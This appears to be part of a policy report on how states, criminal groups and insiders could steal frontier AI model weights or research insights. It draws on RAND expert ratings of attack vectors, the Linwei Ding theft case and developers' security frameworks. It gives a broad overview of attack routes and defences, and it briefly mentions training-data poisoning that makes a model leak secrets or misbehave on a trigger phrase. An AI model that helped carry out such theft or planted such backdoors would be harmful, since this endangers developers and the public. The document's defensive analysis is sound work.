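There is no confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, so RAND asked specialists how likely different attackers would be to succeed. Its two studies cover many methods that no AI company has publicly reported, and they allow a direct comparison between insiders and states. However, the scores are opinions and are easy to misread.

### How RAND scored the theft of weights

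RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from government national security and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and only two specialised in insider threats.

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Five categories cover mainly digital attacks: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them and attacking AI software. The other four are hard-to-get access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (using bribery, extortion and similar methods on people). RAND included a vector if someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented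 thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had been used in cases that were not public.

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5. RAND showed them draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough averages.

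Each RAND score represents a range for the chance that an attack succeeds. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20 to 40%, a 3 means 40 to 60%, a 4 means 60 to 80% and a 5 means more than 80%. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 defences, the weakest of the five levels, so a well-defended developer should do better. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The score also describes the most capable attacker in the class. A 4 at OC3 therefore means that the best-suited syndicate or insider has a 60 to 80% chance of completing that one step against a poorly defended company, rather than of stealing the weights.

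### Routes that a state shares with others

At OC3, the class that includes insiders and criminal syndicates, 13 of the 38 vectors score 4 or 5. The number rises to 18 at OC4, which covers leading states' standard operations, and to 29 at OC5, which covers their top-priority ones. This count is crude because some vectors matter far more than others, but it suggests that a state's standard operation is closer to a strong criminal one than to the same state's best effort.

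The table gives the RAND scores that matter most for comparing insiders with states. RAND did not score lone insiders separately, so the last column is an inference from RAND's descriptions.

| Route | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Use to a lone insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 5 | 5 | 5 | High, since colleagues trust them |
| Expanding access already gained | 5 | 5 | 5 | High, with some technical skill |
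| Using exposed passwords or keys | 4 | 5 | 5 | High |
| Finding less secure copies of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 | High, if they know where to look |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 | Depends on where they work |
| Bribing someone or winning their cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 | Low; they are more likely to be the target |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 | Low; they are more likely to be the target |
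| Finding and using a single secret software flaw | 4 | 5 | 5 | Low |
| Tampering with code the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 | Some, if they write or approve code |
| Using secret software flaws at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 | None |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 | Some, inside the office |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 3 | 5 | None |
| Gaining leverage over the whole company | 1 | 3 | 5 | None |
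| Defeating locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 3 | 5 | Some, with a valid badge |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 | None |

None of the 38 vectors is simply an employee copying files that their job allows them to open, as Linwei Ding did. RAND treats insiders as a danger that runs through many of its categories, and its scores for bribery and extortion rate an attacker's chance of making an insider help. The study therefore has no score for a thief like Ding. The OC3 scores would overstate what he could do, because many of them are for a syndicate of ten professional hackers.

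A lone insider and a state can both look for a forgotten copy of the weights, use a password left in a file, or persuade a colleague to grant access. If an insider gets the weights in one of these ways, a state probably could too, since it can recruit an employee or take over an employee's account.

Extortion, supply chain attacks and secret software flaws can all score 4 at OC3, so they are not limited to states. A lone insider is unlikely to use them, but a criminal syndicate could.

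### What usually takes a state

Nine attack vectors score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. They include placing job candidates, gaining leverage over a company, armed break-ins, and reading the electrical or acoustic signals that computers leak. (RAND counts eight in its text, but its table has nine.)

Candidate placement matters most for the comparison with insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a state can train its own people and help them become strong applicants for sensitive jobs, sometimes long before it has chosen a target company. Once hired, they would have the same kind of access as any other employee. The score for candidate placement rises from 1 at OC3 to 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5. Leverage over a company follows the same pattern. An investor or donor linked to a state could provide money on innocent-looking terms and later use its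 position to demand access.

The state's advantage with software flaws is that it can have more of them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND reports market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million each, so an OC3 syndicate with a budget of $1 million could buy several cheap ones but not the most expensive. China requires people who discover such flaws to tell the state before they tell the maker. An attacker with 50 zero-days may have a way through every layer of a defence that might stop an attacker with two.

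States can also attack the supply chain in ways that criminals usually can't. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria, planted malicious software in it and sent it on. They also cite Crypto AG, a technology company that the American and German intelligence agencies secretly owned. Tampering with a popular free software package is far easier, and their experts thought even amateurs could do it.

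Physical operations can run for years. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, American intelligence did not find the device until 1952. A bug like this could pick up a conversation about a training method but not a model's weights.

The boundary between criminals and states is less certain than the scores make it appear. Armed break-ins score 1 at OC3, but in RAND's example, robbers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and stole servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. The low score may still be reasonable, because it accounts for whether attackers would take that risk to steal weights. Robbers who want equipment to resell may not know which machine holds a model.

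### An insider as one step in an operation

The capability table rates each route separately, but a real operation would normally combine several, so a one-point difference in the table can become a large difference over the whole operation. If stealing the weights takes three independent steps and the attacker has a 70% chance at each, the middle of the range for a score of 4, the whole theft succeeds 34% of the time. With a 90% chance at each step, the middle of the range for a 5, it succeeds 73% of the time.

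A state also has more ways to take each step. If bribing an employee and hacking that employee's laptop each fail 30% of the time, both would fail only 9% of the time. In practice, the second attempt could be harder because the first might have alerted the company.

The Stuxnet malware operation against Iran's nuclear programme shows how many routes of attack a state can combine. It used at least four zero-days, according to RAND. The attackers also set up front companies and first attacked five suppliers, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. RAND also cites a 2019 news report that a mechanic plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. If the report is right, one person with ordinary physical access completed a step that would have been hard to do from outside, without any of the skills the rest of the operation required. Stuxnet is only a partial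 parallel to weight theft, because its purpose was sabotage and nobody had to move terabytes of data out of the building.

An insider might help an attacker without knowing it. RAND describes how the attacker could disrupt an important service in the hope that staff, hurrying to fix it, would connect a device to a system meant to stay isolated. Such connections also happen by accident. One expert told RAND that tests on classified government networks found about 300 unintended communications a year.

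Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that an intelligence service may coerce someone by persuading them to break a seemingly minor rule, then revealing that it was a serious offence and threatening to report them. An employee who had already stolen files for themselves would be especially vulnerable, because a state that found out could offer to keep quiet in return for more files.

A state intelligence service working with an employee in Ding's position could have used his documents about Google's data centres to plan an attack, used his account to begin it, and then relied on its own hackers for the steps he could not take.

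### Ideas are easier to get at

For the 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely. The team also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Participants gave yes-or-no ratings of whether an attack was feasible and whether a company could counter it, and the team combined these and converted them to a five-point scale. It then compared the two sets of ratings to look for draft security levels that were too weak or too strong for the attackers they were meant to stop.

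These scores mean something different from the 2024 ones. They combine yes-or-no answers, so they measure how many experts thought an attack was feasible, not how likely it was to succeed. An attack would get a high score if all 20 experts answered yes, even if each thought it had a modest chance of success.

The new list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six as new:

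- drawing information out of an employee in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

They say the other 38 come from the 2024 study, but the earlier list had no separate entry for eight of them, including seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants.

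Participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the greatest threat. They worried about spies recruiting employees and about employees accidentally revealing information at a conference or party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants rated these threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In 2024, RAND had scored every form of human intelligence at 1 for both OC1 and OC2. Both judgements could be right, because bribing someone who can copy the weights takes money and planning, while getting a researcher to talk about their work may take only a friendly question. The change in rating method between the studies could also explain some of the difference.

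Amateurs could also use exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering, former employees and tampered software. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these routes work mainly because the defender makes mistakes, so an attacker needs little skill. They also cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired hackers tried to get sensitive information just by looking around. The hackers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and nearly half took less than 15 minutes.

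States can use any route open to amateurs, so an intelligence service's special methods make less difference to stealing insights than to stealing weights. On these ratings, employee thefts are considerably better evidence that a state could obtain insights than that it could obtain weights.

The experts agreed strongly that the main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing research so that as few people as possible know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose an informal version at ISL2, sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it, and much stricter separation at the higher levels. They recommend compartmentalisation because isolating insights completely would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The 2024 study could examine one by one the settings that hold weights, such as training systems and public services, but a developer could not list every place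 an insight might turn up.

### Where the experts disagreed

Experts in RAND's 2024 study agreed most about digital attacks and the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about human intelligence, physical access and supply chains, and about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do. The scores that matter most for state theft are therefore the least settled. Answers on whether someone could reconstruct a model's weights by sending it enough queries ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

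The experts disagreed even more about defence. RAND reports that some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If SL3 is enough, a company that fixes the weaknesses that let insiders steal its weights will have gone a long way towards stopping states too. But if no system can stop an OC5 operation, a leading state that cared enough could take the weights however well the company controlled its employees, and Ding's success would add almost no reason to worry.

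RAND found that the experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens and said that weights could not be secure otherwise. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The number of people with access affects how many employees a state could usefully recruit and how many a company would have to watch.

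In the 2026 study, participants' views on physical security partly depended on their professional background. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential. The intelligence specialists may have known of secret operations that justified the expense. They may also have been used to protecting secrets for governments, which can accept far more inconvenience than a company can.

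### How much the ratings can prove

We can't check these scores by counting how often attacks succeed, because there are no known outcomes to count. Evidence that someone has used a method against another target shows that it can work, but not whether its chance of success against an AI developer is 30% or 70%.

The expert groups are also small. Some of the 2024 scores may depend on only a few people, since most participants commented on fewer than half of the vectors. In the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list three participants with expertise in human intelligence attacks but only one with expertise in AI research. A group with more AI researchers might have judged differently how much a person could learn from a chat at a conference.

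The two studies are not independent. Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took the attacker classes, the security levels and most of the method from the earlier study. Where the studies agree, the second therefore only weakly confirms the first. Some contributors also had commercial interests. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company, co-authored the 2024 study. Irregular could benefit if developers took the threat more seriously, though nothing suggests that this changed the scores.

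RAND thinks its ratings may be too low, because experts can't score methods they have never heard of and states keep their best ones secret. The ratings also predate the AI-assisted hacking campaigns that Anthropic reported. But they assume SL1 defences, so they overstate what every attacker could do against a well-protected developer. These biases affect comparisons between attackers less than they affect the probabilities, so the comparisons are probably more reliable.

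In their 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use Ding's indictment as their example of the risk from former employees, although he copied the files while he still worked at Google. The workshop took place 14 months after his arrest, so many of the participants had probably heard of the case. Anyone who cites both Ding and that study as reasons to expect insider theft is therefore partly counting the same case twice. This is less of a problem for the 2024 ratings, because RAND had published an interim version in 2023, before anyone outside the investigation could have known about him.

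## Which protections each theft would test

A theft tests a protection only if the thief has to get past it. Linwei Ding had to get past Google's upload monitoring, for example, but no public account describes him encountering the controls around Google's weights.

RAND assigned each measure to a security level (SL) by identifying the weakest class of attacker with more than a minimal chance of carrying out the attack that the measure blocks. It then adjusted the results with its experts. Insider-threat programmes first appear at SL3, while hardware limits on outgoing data appear only at SL4, where the attacker is a state.

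### Protections for documents

Ding got past Google's data-loss prevention software by pasting text into a notes application. xAI's software recorded Xuechen Li's alleged upload, but the company took 17 days to notice. Such monitoring can catch an employee, but often after the files have been taken.

An insider couldn't paste model weights into a note, and would have to move a very large file or many pieces of one. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for developers to log every sensitive interaction and track copies of the weights across their networks. SL3 adds software that looks for unusual behaviour. A state's hackers might also alter the logs, so SL4 calls for hardware to protect the logs.

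In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to install honeypots, including fake model weights. A honeypot is a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any attempt to open it is suspicious. It could expose an engineer or a foreign hacker who doesn't know which files are fake. Anthropic has not said whether anyone has opened one.

Narrow access means letting people open only the files they need for their work. Ding had permission to open the files he copied, so he didn't defeat this protection. His lawyers' claim about 160,000 people, if correct, suggests that Google had set the limits too widely. Tighter limits would have left him with less to take. Anthropic's 2024 plans included several clearance levels and separate compartments for different assets, such as its training techniques.

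A developer can go further with weights. At SL3, authorised staff use them only through software designed to make copying difficult, so very few people need to handle the file itself. A state would then have to recruit one of those few, take over their account or find a flaw in the software. RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers need to limit access to so few people. There is no public data on how many thefts narrow access prevents.

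Background checks would probably not have stopped Ding, whose first known contact with the recruiter in China came after Google had hired him. His case better tests whether a company notices warning signs after hiring someone. While Google still employed him, he spent months in China and became chief executive of another company. An insider-threat programme teaches staff to recognise signs like these and gives them a way to report what they see. A single report can expose an insider, as the tip about Ding did.

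A state can prepare a candidate with a clean record, or recruit someone who passed the checks years ago. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of staff. The company would interview people in the top two tiers and their referees, and would monitor staff more closely the more sensitive their access. Some restrictions would continue after staff left.

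The proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force calls these tiers the strongest feasible private substitute for government security clearances, but doesn't know whether a private substitute is good enough. Public evidence can't settle this, because a spy who fails an interview or decides not to apply rarely becomes a public case.

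### Protections for weights

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), by May 2025 any employee who needed access to the company's model weights had to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expired automatically. No public account suggests that Ding faced a control like this. An insider stealing weights would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, or find a copy that the approval system didn't cover.

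Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person is willing to refuse. Ding persuaded a former intern to scan Ding's badge while Ding was in China, and someone that obliging might also approve an access request with few questions. A state could try to recruit both people or take over both accounts. The two-person rule makes a single stolen account less useful, but there is no public example of it stopping an attempt to take weights.

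Egress limits didn't affect Ding because his files were small enough to pass under almost any practical cap. They would greatly hinder anyone sending weights over a network, whether an employee or a foreign hacker. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, because an attacker who controls the software could otherwise switch the limit off. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on the connection itself, meant to work even if every other protection fails.

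A thief might also hide the weights in traffic that looks normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to slow this kind of theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Otherwise, the evidence for egress limits is mostly calculation. Anthropic reports that setting the limits made it better able to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems. It has not published the limits or said how they performed in a simulated attack.

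A developer can encrypt weights on a disk or while they cross a network, but a chip normally needs them unencrypted to run the model. At that point, someone who controls the server may be able to copy them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the hardware that the server's operator can't read.

Confidential computing would not have helped against Ding, since encryption doesn't stop someone who is allowed to read a document. It would seriously hinder an employee or contractor who runs the servers, or a state's hackers who had taken over the servers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although RAND said in mid-2024 that it was not ready for everyday use.

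By March 2026 the technology was still incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and that chip makers leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. Current products also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get the weights out. One research design, Ascend-CC, removes the need to trust the main processor. A developer could also run only a small set of operations that have been checked together, but that would make its software harder to build.

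If Google had kept Ding's documents on an isolated network, which has no connection to the outside world, he could not have uploaded them to a personal account. But few companies would make thousands of engineers work that way for ordinary design documents. To steal model weights from an isolated network, an insider would need to carry them out on a drive. A state could recruit that insider or smuggle in a device, as the attackers behind Stuxnet reportedly did. Isolation makes theft harder but not impossible, even on classified government networks.

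Thiergart and colleagues would isolate the whole network used to develop and train the most sensitive models, then put the weights in more restricted "enclaves" inside it. Only code that the company had tested and digitally signed could run in an enclave. Their proposal is mainly for a company that uses its best model for internal AI research. A model that serves the public needs some connection to the internet, and RAND exempts weights used this way from its strictest isolation.

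### Suppliers and buildings

Supply-chain checks are meant to stop attackers from getting in through software, equipment or companies that a developer relies on. Ding didn't need to get in this way, and an insider taking weights probably wouldn't either, unless they could tamper with code that others would approve. Suppliers are an obvious route for a state, and APT10 allegedly got in through the companies that ran its victims' computers.

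Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vendors, scans outside software for problems and requires partners that host its models to use equivalent controls. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Having access to a model is different from having its weights, but the report suggests that a supplier's access can be a weak point even at a company with strict rules.

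Training data can also carry an attack, for instance by teaching a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it. They admit that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

Google's physical security played a small part in Ding's case, because he copied the documents on his own laptop and didn't need to get through any locked door. The badge scans did make it look as though he was in California. Someone taking weights on a portable drive would face more physical protections. At SL3, guards search the building for unauthorised devices, and SL4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights.

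For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Entrances would stop one person from following another through, and shielded racks would block the signals that computers leak. The rules draw on long government experience, but no one has published a test of them at an AI developer. They are meant to stop a spy or an intruder more than an engineer copying files at his desk.

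| Protection | First level with a similar RAND measure | Did Ding's theft test it? | Would an insider taking weights? | Would a state taking weights? | Public evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-loss prevention and upload monitoring | SL2 | Yes, and he evaded it for about a year | Yes, with a much larger transfer | Yes, and it might alter the logs | Mixed; companies have caught some employees, often late |
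| Narrow access | SL1 | Partly; he was allowed to open the files | Yes | Yes, through a recruit or a stolen account | No figures; experts disagree about how narrow access to weights should be |
| Background checks and insider-threat programmes | SL3 | Mainly what Google noticed after hiring him | Yes | Yes, especially with a planted employee | Little, since successes rarely become public |
| Approval by two or more people | SL3 | No | Yes | Yes, unless it found another copy | No public example of a theft it stopped |
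| Egress limits | SL4 | No | Yes, unless they used a drive | Yes, on any network route | Mostly calculation |
| Encryption while in use | SL4 | No | Yes, if they controlled the servers | Yes | Research designs, with known gaps in products |
| Isolated networks | SL4 for storage, SL5 for complete isolation | No | Yes | Yes | Government use, but attackers have crossed them |
| Supply-chain checks | SL1 | No | Rarely | Yes, on many routes | Little on attacks prevented |
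| Physical security | SL1 | Only the badge records | Yes, if they used a drive | Yes, on some routes | Government experience, but no published test at an AI developer |

To prevent a repeat of Ding's theft, Google might improve its software's ability to recognise pasted text, let fewer people into its document library and search an employee's full upload history whenever it found one suspicious transfer. These changes would also make it harder for a state to steal design documents or algorithmic insights, and could deny it some of the information it needed to plan an attack on the weights.

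But Google could do all of this without changing who approves access to its weights, how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, or what happens when a supplier is compromised. If five years then passed without an employee stealing a document, outsiders would have some reason to trust Google's document controls, but they would still know almost nothing about whether Google could stop a state from stealing its weights.

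### What Anthropic claims, and whom it excludes

Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it protects weights. In May 2025 it introduced its ASL-3 protections with its Claude Opus 4 model. It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. The company described more than 100 new security controls. 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles.

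Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It counted criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees among these attackers, along with state-sponsored groups whose methods were not aimed at any particular company. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether through new hacking techniques or by recruiting an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic justified these exclusions by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what those attackers could already do.

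Anthropic also doesn't claim that it can stop all of its own staff from stealing weights. Its claim covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access or can request it for a limited time. The two-person rule therefore applies mainly to people outside that claim, although it still protects against an outsider who takes over one of their accounts.

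Anthropic broadened this exclusion on 14 May 2025 to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Earlier that year, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's own record of the changes. Whether the exclusion covers an engineer with Ding's job, who works on data-centre software, depends on whether he could request access to the machines that process weights.

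The 2025 claim covers neither of the thefts that worry people most, one by an employee with access to the weights who decides to take them and one by a state that deliberately sets out to steal them. Those attackers may still fail. Many of the controls would hinder a state, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. The claim also covers only weights. Anthropic says it protects its other intellectual property under a broader programme, so the ASL-3 account includes little about the protection of material like Ding's.

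*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. That seems higher than what Anthropic was prepared to promise in May 2025, because RAND intends SL3 to stop insiders, including people authorised to use the weights, and Anthropic's promise excluded the most dangerous insiders.

### The 2026 policy and the other developers

Anthropic's original policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards, including against weight theft, if a model reached a certain level of capability. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" when a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It recommends the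 same level of security when AI can automate or greatly accelerate the work of leading research teams.

SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers and wants to log all critical development work. AI would search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

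Anthropic also recommends that, at the research threshold, a developer be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, including its chief executive, could not use that access to make a catastrophe much more likely. This standard is far higher than the one Anthropic claimed to meet in 2025, but it is only a recommendation.

The company's explanation is that stopping development while less careful rivals continued could make the world more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Both arguments have some force, but the result is that Anthropic now recommends a state-level standard of security, with no date by which it must meet that standard.

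Anthropic had chosen and begun two of its ambitious security projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The public version of the roadmap omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so an intelligence service that recruited one of them could presumably read it too.

Google DeepMind also uses RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability it tracks. Outsiders can see from these recommendations how much security the company thinks a model will need, but not how much it has in place.

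Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, and a former security chief at Google DeepMind for helping with the SL5 draft, but note that being thanked doesn't mean endorsing the whole document. These contributions show that the companies take state attackers seriously enough to discuss them, but they don't commit any of the three companies to the standard.

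### Who has checked

Outside auditors reviewed the first design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also holds several common security certifications that required audits, and it hires specialists to attack its systems. Certifications such as ISO 27001 mainly cover whether a company manages security in an organised way, so they are not evidence that it could keep out an intelligence service. Anthropic's account doesn't include the results of the simulated attacks.

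The 2026 policy adds regular Risk Reports, which at the research threshold should go to at least one independent outside expert. This review could become a useful check on security if the reviewer can see the parts of the reports that the public can't. The reviewer would also need to know how states attack companies, which is a different skill from judging whether a model is dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but describe most efforts to manage AI risk as voluntary. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) study seven sets of security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care, then compare four ways of overseeing AI developers' security. They rate self-regulation low for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply. They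 rate government-enforced rules high on both, but find that these would burden the industry most.

In the RAND team's version of government enforcement, inspectors would visit companies and government hackers would test their defences. A government that runs its own intelligence operations knows far more about the methods of OC4 and OC5 attackers than a private auditor does, and could try some of them without publishing the details. These ratings are the team's judgements about hypothetical schemes, so they are more useful as a guide to the trade-offs than as a forecast.

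### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

RAND says SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. Developers would have to stop trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most important points, and might have to build data centres differently. They would also need four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3, and have to prioritise preventing leaks over other goals.

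SL5 doubles the number of layers to eight. Anyone physically near the weights would need supervision, and the company would buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources or make its own. If a service broke down, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the fault, even if customers were waiting. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, partly because they differed widely on what the measures would cost and how much they would help.

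The change would affect researchers' daily work. Under the SL5 Task Force's draft, anyone trying a new way of training or examining a sensitive model would first have to get the code tested and signed, so an experiment that takes an afternoon now could take much longer. Large transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted physical drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The Task Force suggests that sending updates by drive once a day might get around this, but calls the idea speculative.

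These burdens help explain why a company might protect its documents well and still stop short of SL4. Recognising copied text or removing old permissions affects most engineers only slightly. A developer that slows all its research to keep out a foreign intelligence service may lose its lead to competitors that don't, and see no visible benefit.

Money alone would not get a developer to SL5. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Government could vet staff, share intelligence about planned attacks and draw on its experience of protecting secrets from other states. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need classified contracts or new laws to get this help.

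### What developers still need to build

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft focuses on work that has to start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. A company that waited until it discovered that a state had broken into its systems would be too late to do most of this work.

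Some of the missing protections appear in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts on what the field should work on. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing and using weights ranked eighth. RAND had recommended developing similar modules two years earlier. Such a module would hold the weights and let other systems use them only through a narrow connection, so an attacker who took over the surrounding computers still couldn't copy them.

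The participants put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, and better sharing of information about attacks second. A developer can't install either of these, so the participants evidently thought that governments would have to do part of the work, which fits RAND's view of SL5.

Reliable methods for auditing AI companies' security came seventh. Without them, a developer that had reached SL4 would struggle to prove it. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security audits and could profit from this recommendation. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, and the developers' own documents show the need for audits. But the Irregular staff also helped design the interviews and workshop, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

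## Arguments from insider cases to state theft of weights

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's defences, so people who warn that a state could steal model weights have to argue from public cases, expert opinion and the record of intelligence services. Linwei Ding's theft from Google appears in several of these warnings, usually alongside other evidence.

### What the advocates offer as evidence

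Within months of Ding's arrest, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the theft "probably just the tip of the iceberg" in *Lock down the labs*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought Google probably had the best security of any AI developer, yet Ding got past it by pasting material into a notes application. He added that Ding was caught only because he made mistakes, such as starting a prominent company in China. That is roughly right, since a tip about Ding's presentation in Beijing exposed the main theft.

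Aschenbrenner used Ding to show that Google's controls were weak, but his case about state theft rested mostly on other evidence. He listed what intelligence services had done elsewhere, including stealing 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He also cited an unnamed security expert, who thought China could probably take the weights of a human-level AI even if developers made an all-out private effort to stop it. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that American laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. Andreessen's reason was that getting in would be easy, for instance by bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops, but that doesn't show China had done it.

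Aschenbrenner thought protecting algorithmic insights was more urgent than protecting weights. "Securing model weights doesn't matter that much right now," he wrote, because a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe for building it. He predicted that key algorithmic breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and no public evidence shows whether he was right.

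Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) gave a date for the theft of weights. It supports AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress in which China steals the leading American model in early 2027 and the US government finds out within a month. Dean relied partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, which showed a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than most.

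Dean also assumed that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American developer's most sensitive information were passing it to the other side. With about 1,000 such employees, that would be five people. He described the rate as roughly consistent with the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. A wartime government project is a weak basis for estimating the number of spies in a technology company, and the atomic spies passed on designs and know-how, which are more like algorithmic insights than weights.

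Legislators have drawn the inference more directly. On 29 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They began with the jury's verdict against Ding, then described the theft of weights as "less like the PRC stealing a blueprint" and more like the theft of a finished product. That distinction is right, but Ding stole blueprints, so it makes his case weaker evidence about weights. The judge has also since overturned the espionage counts.

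In letters to five developers dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna focused on the damage that stolen weights could do. According to Alper, Khanna wrote that China could wipe out America's lead with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that a hostile non-state group with such weights could endanger all of humanity. Neither claim is evidence that anyone has stolen weights or could do so. No developer appears to have replied publicly.

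At a House Intelligence Committee hearing that July, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's MSS would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. Their experience makes them credible about what the MSS wants, but Defense One does not report that any witness described a theft of weights.

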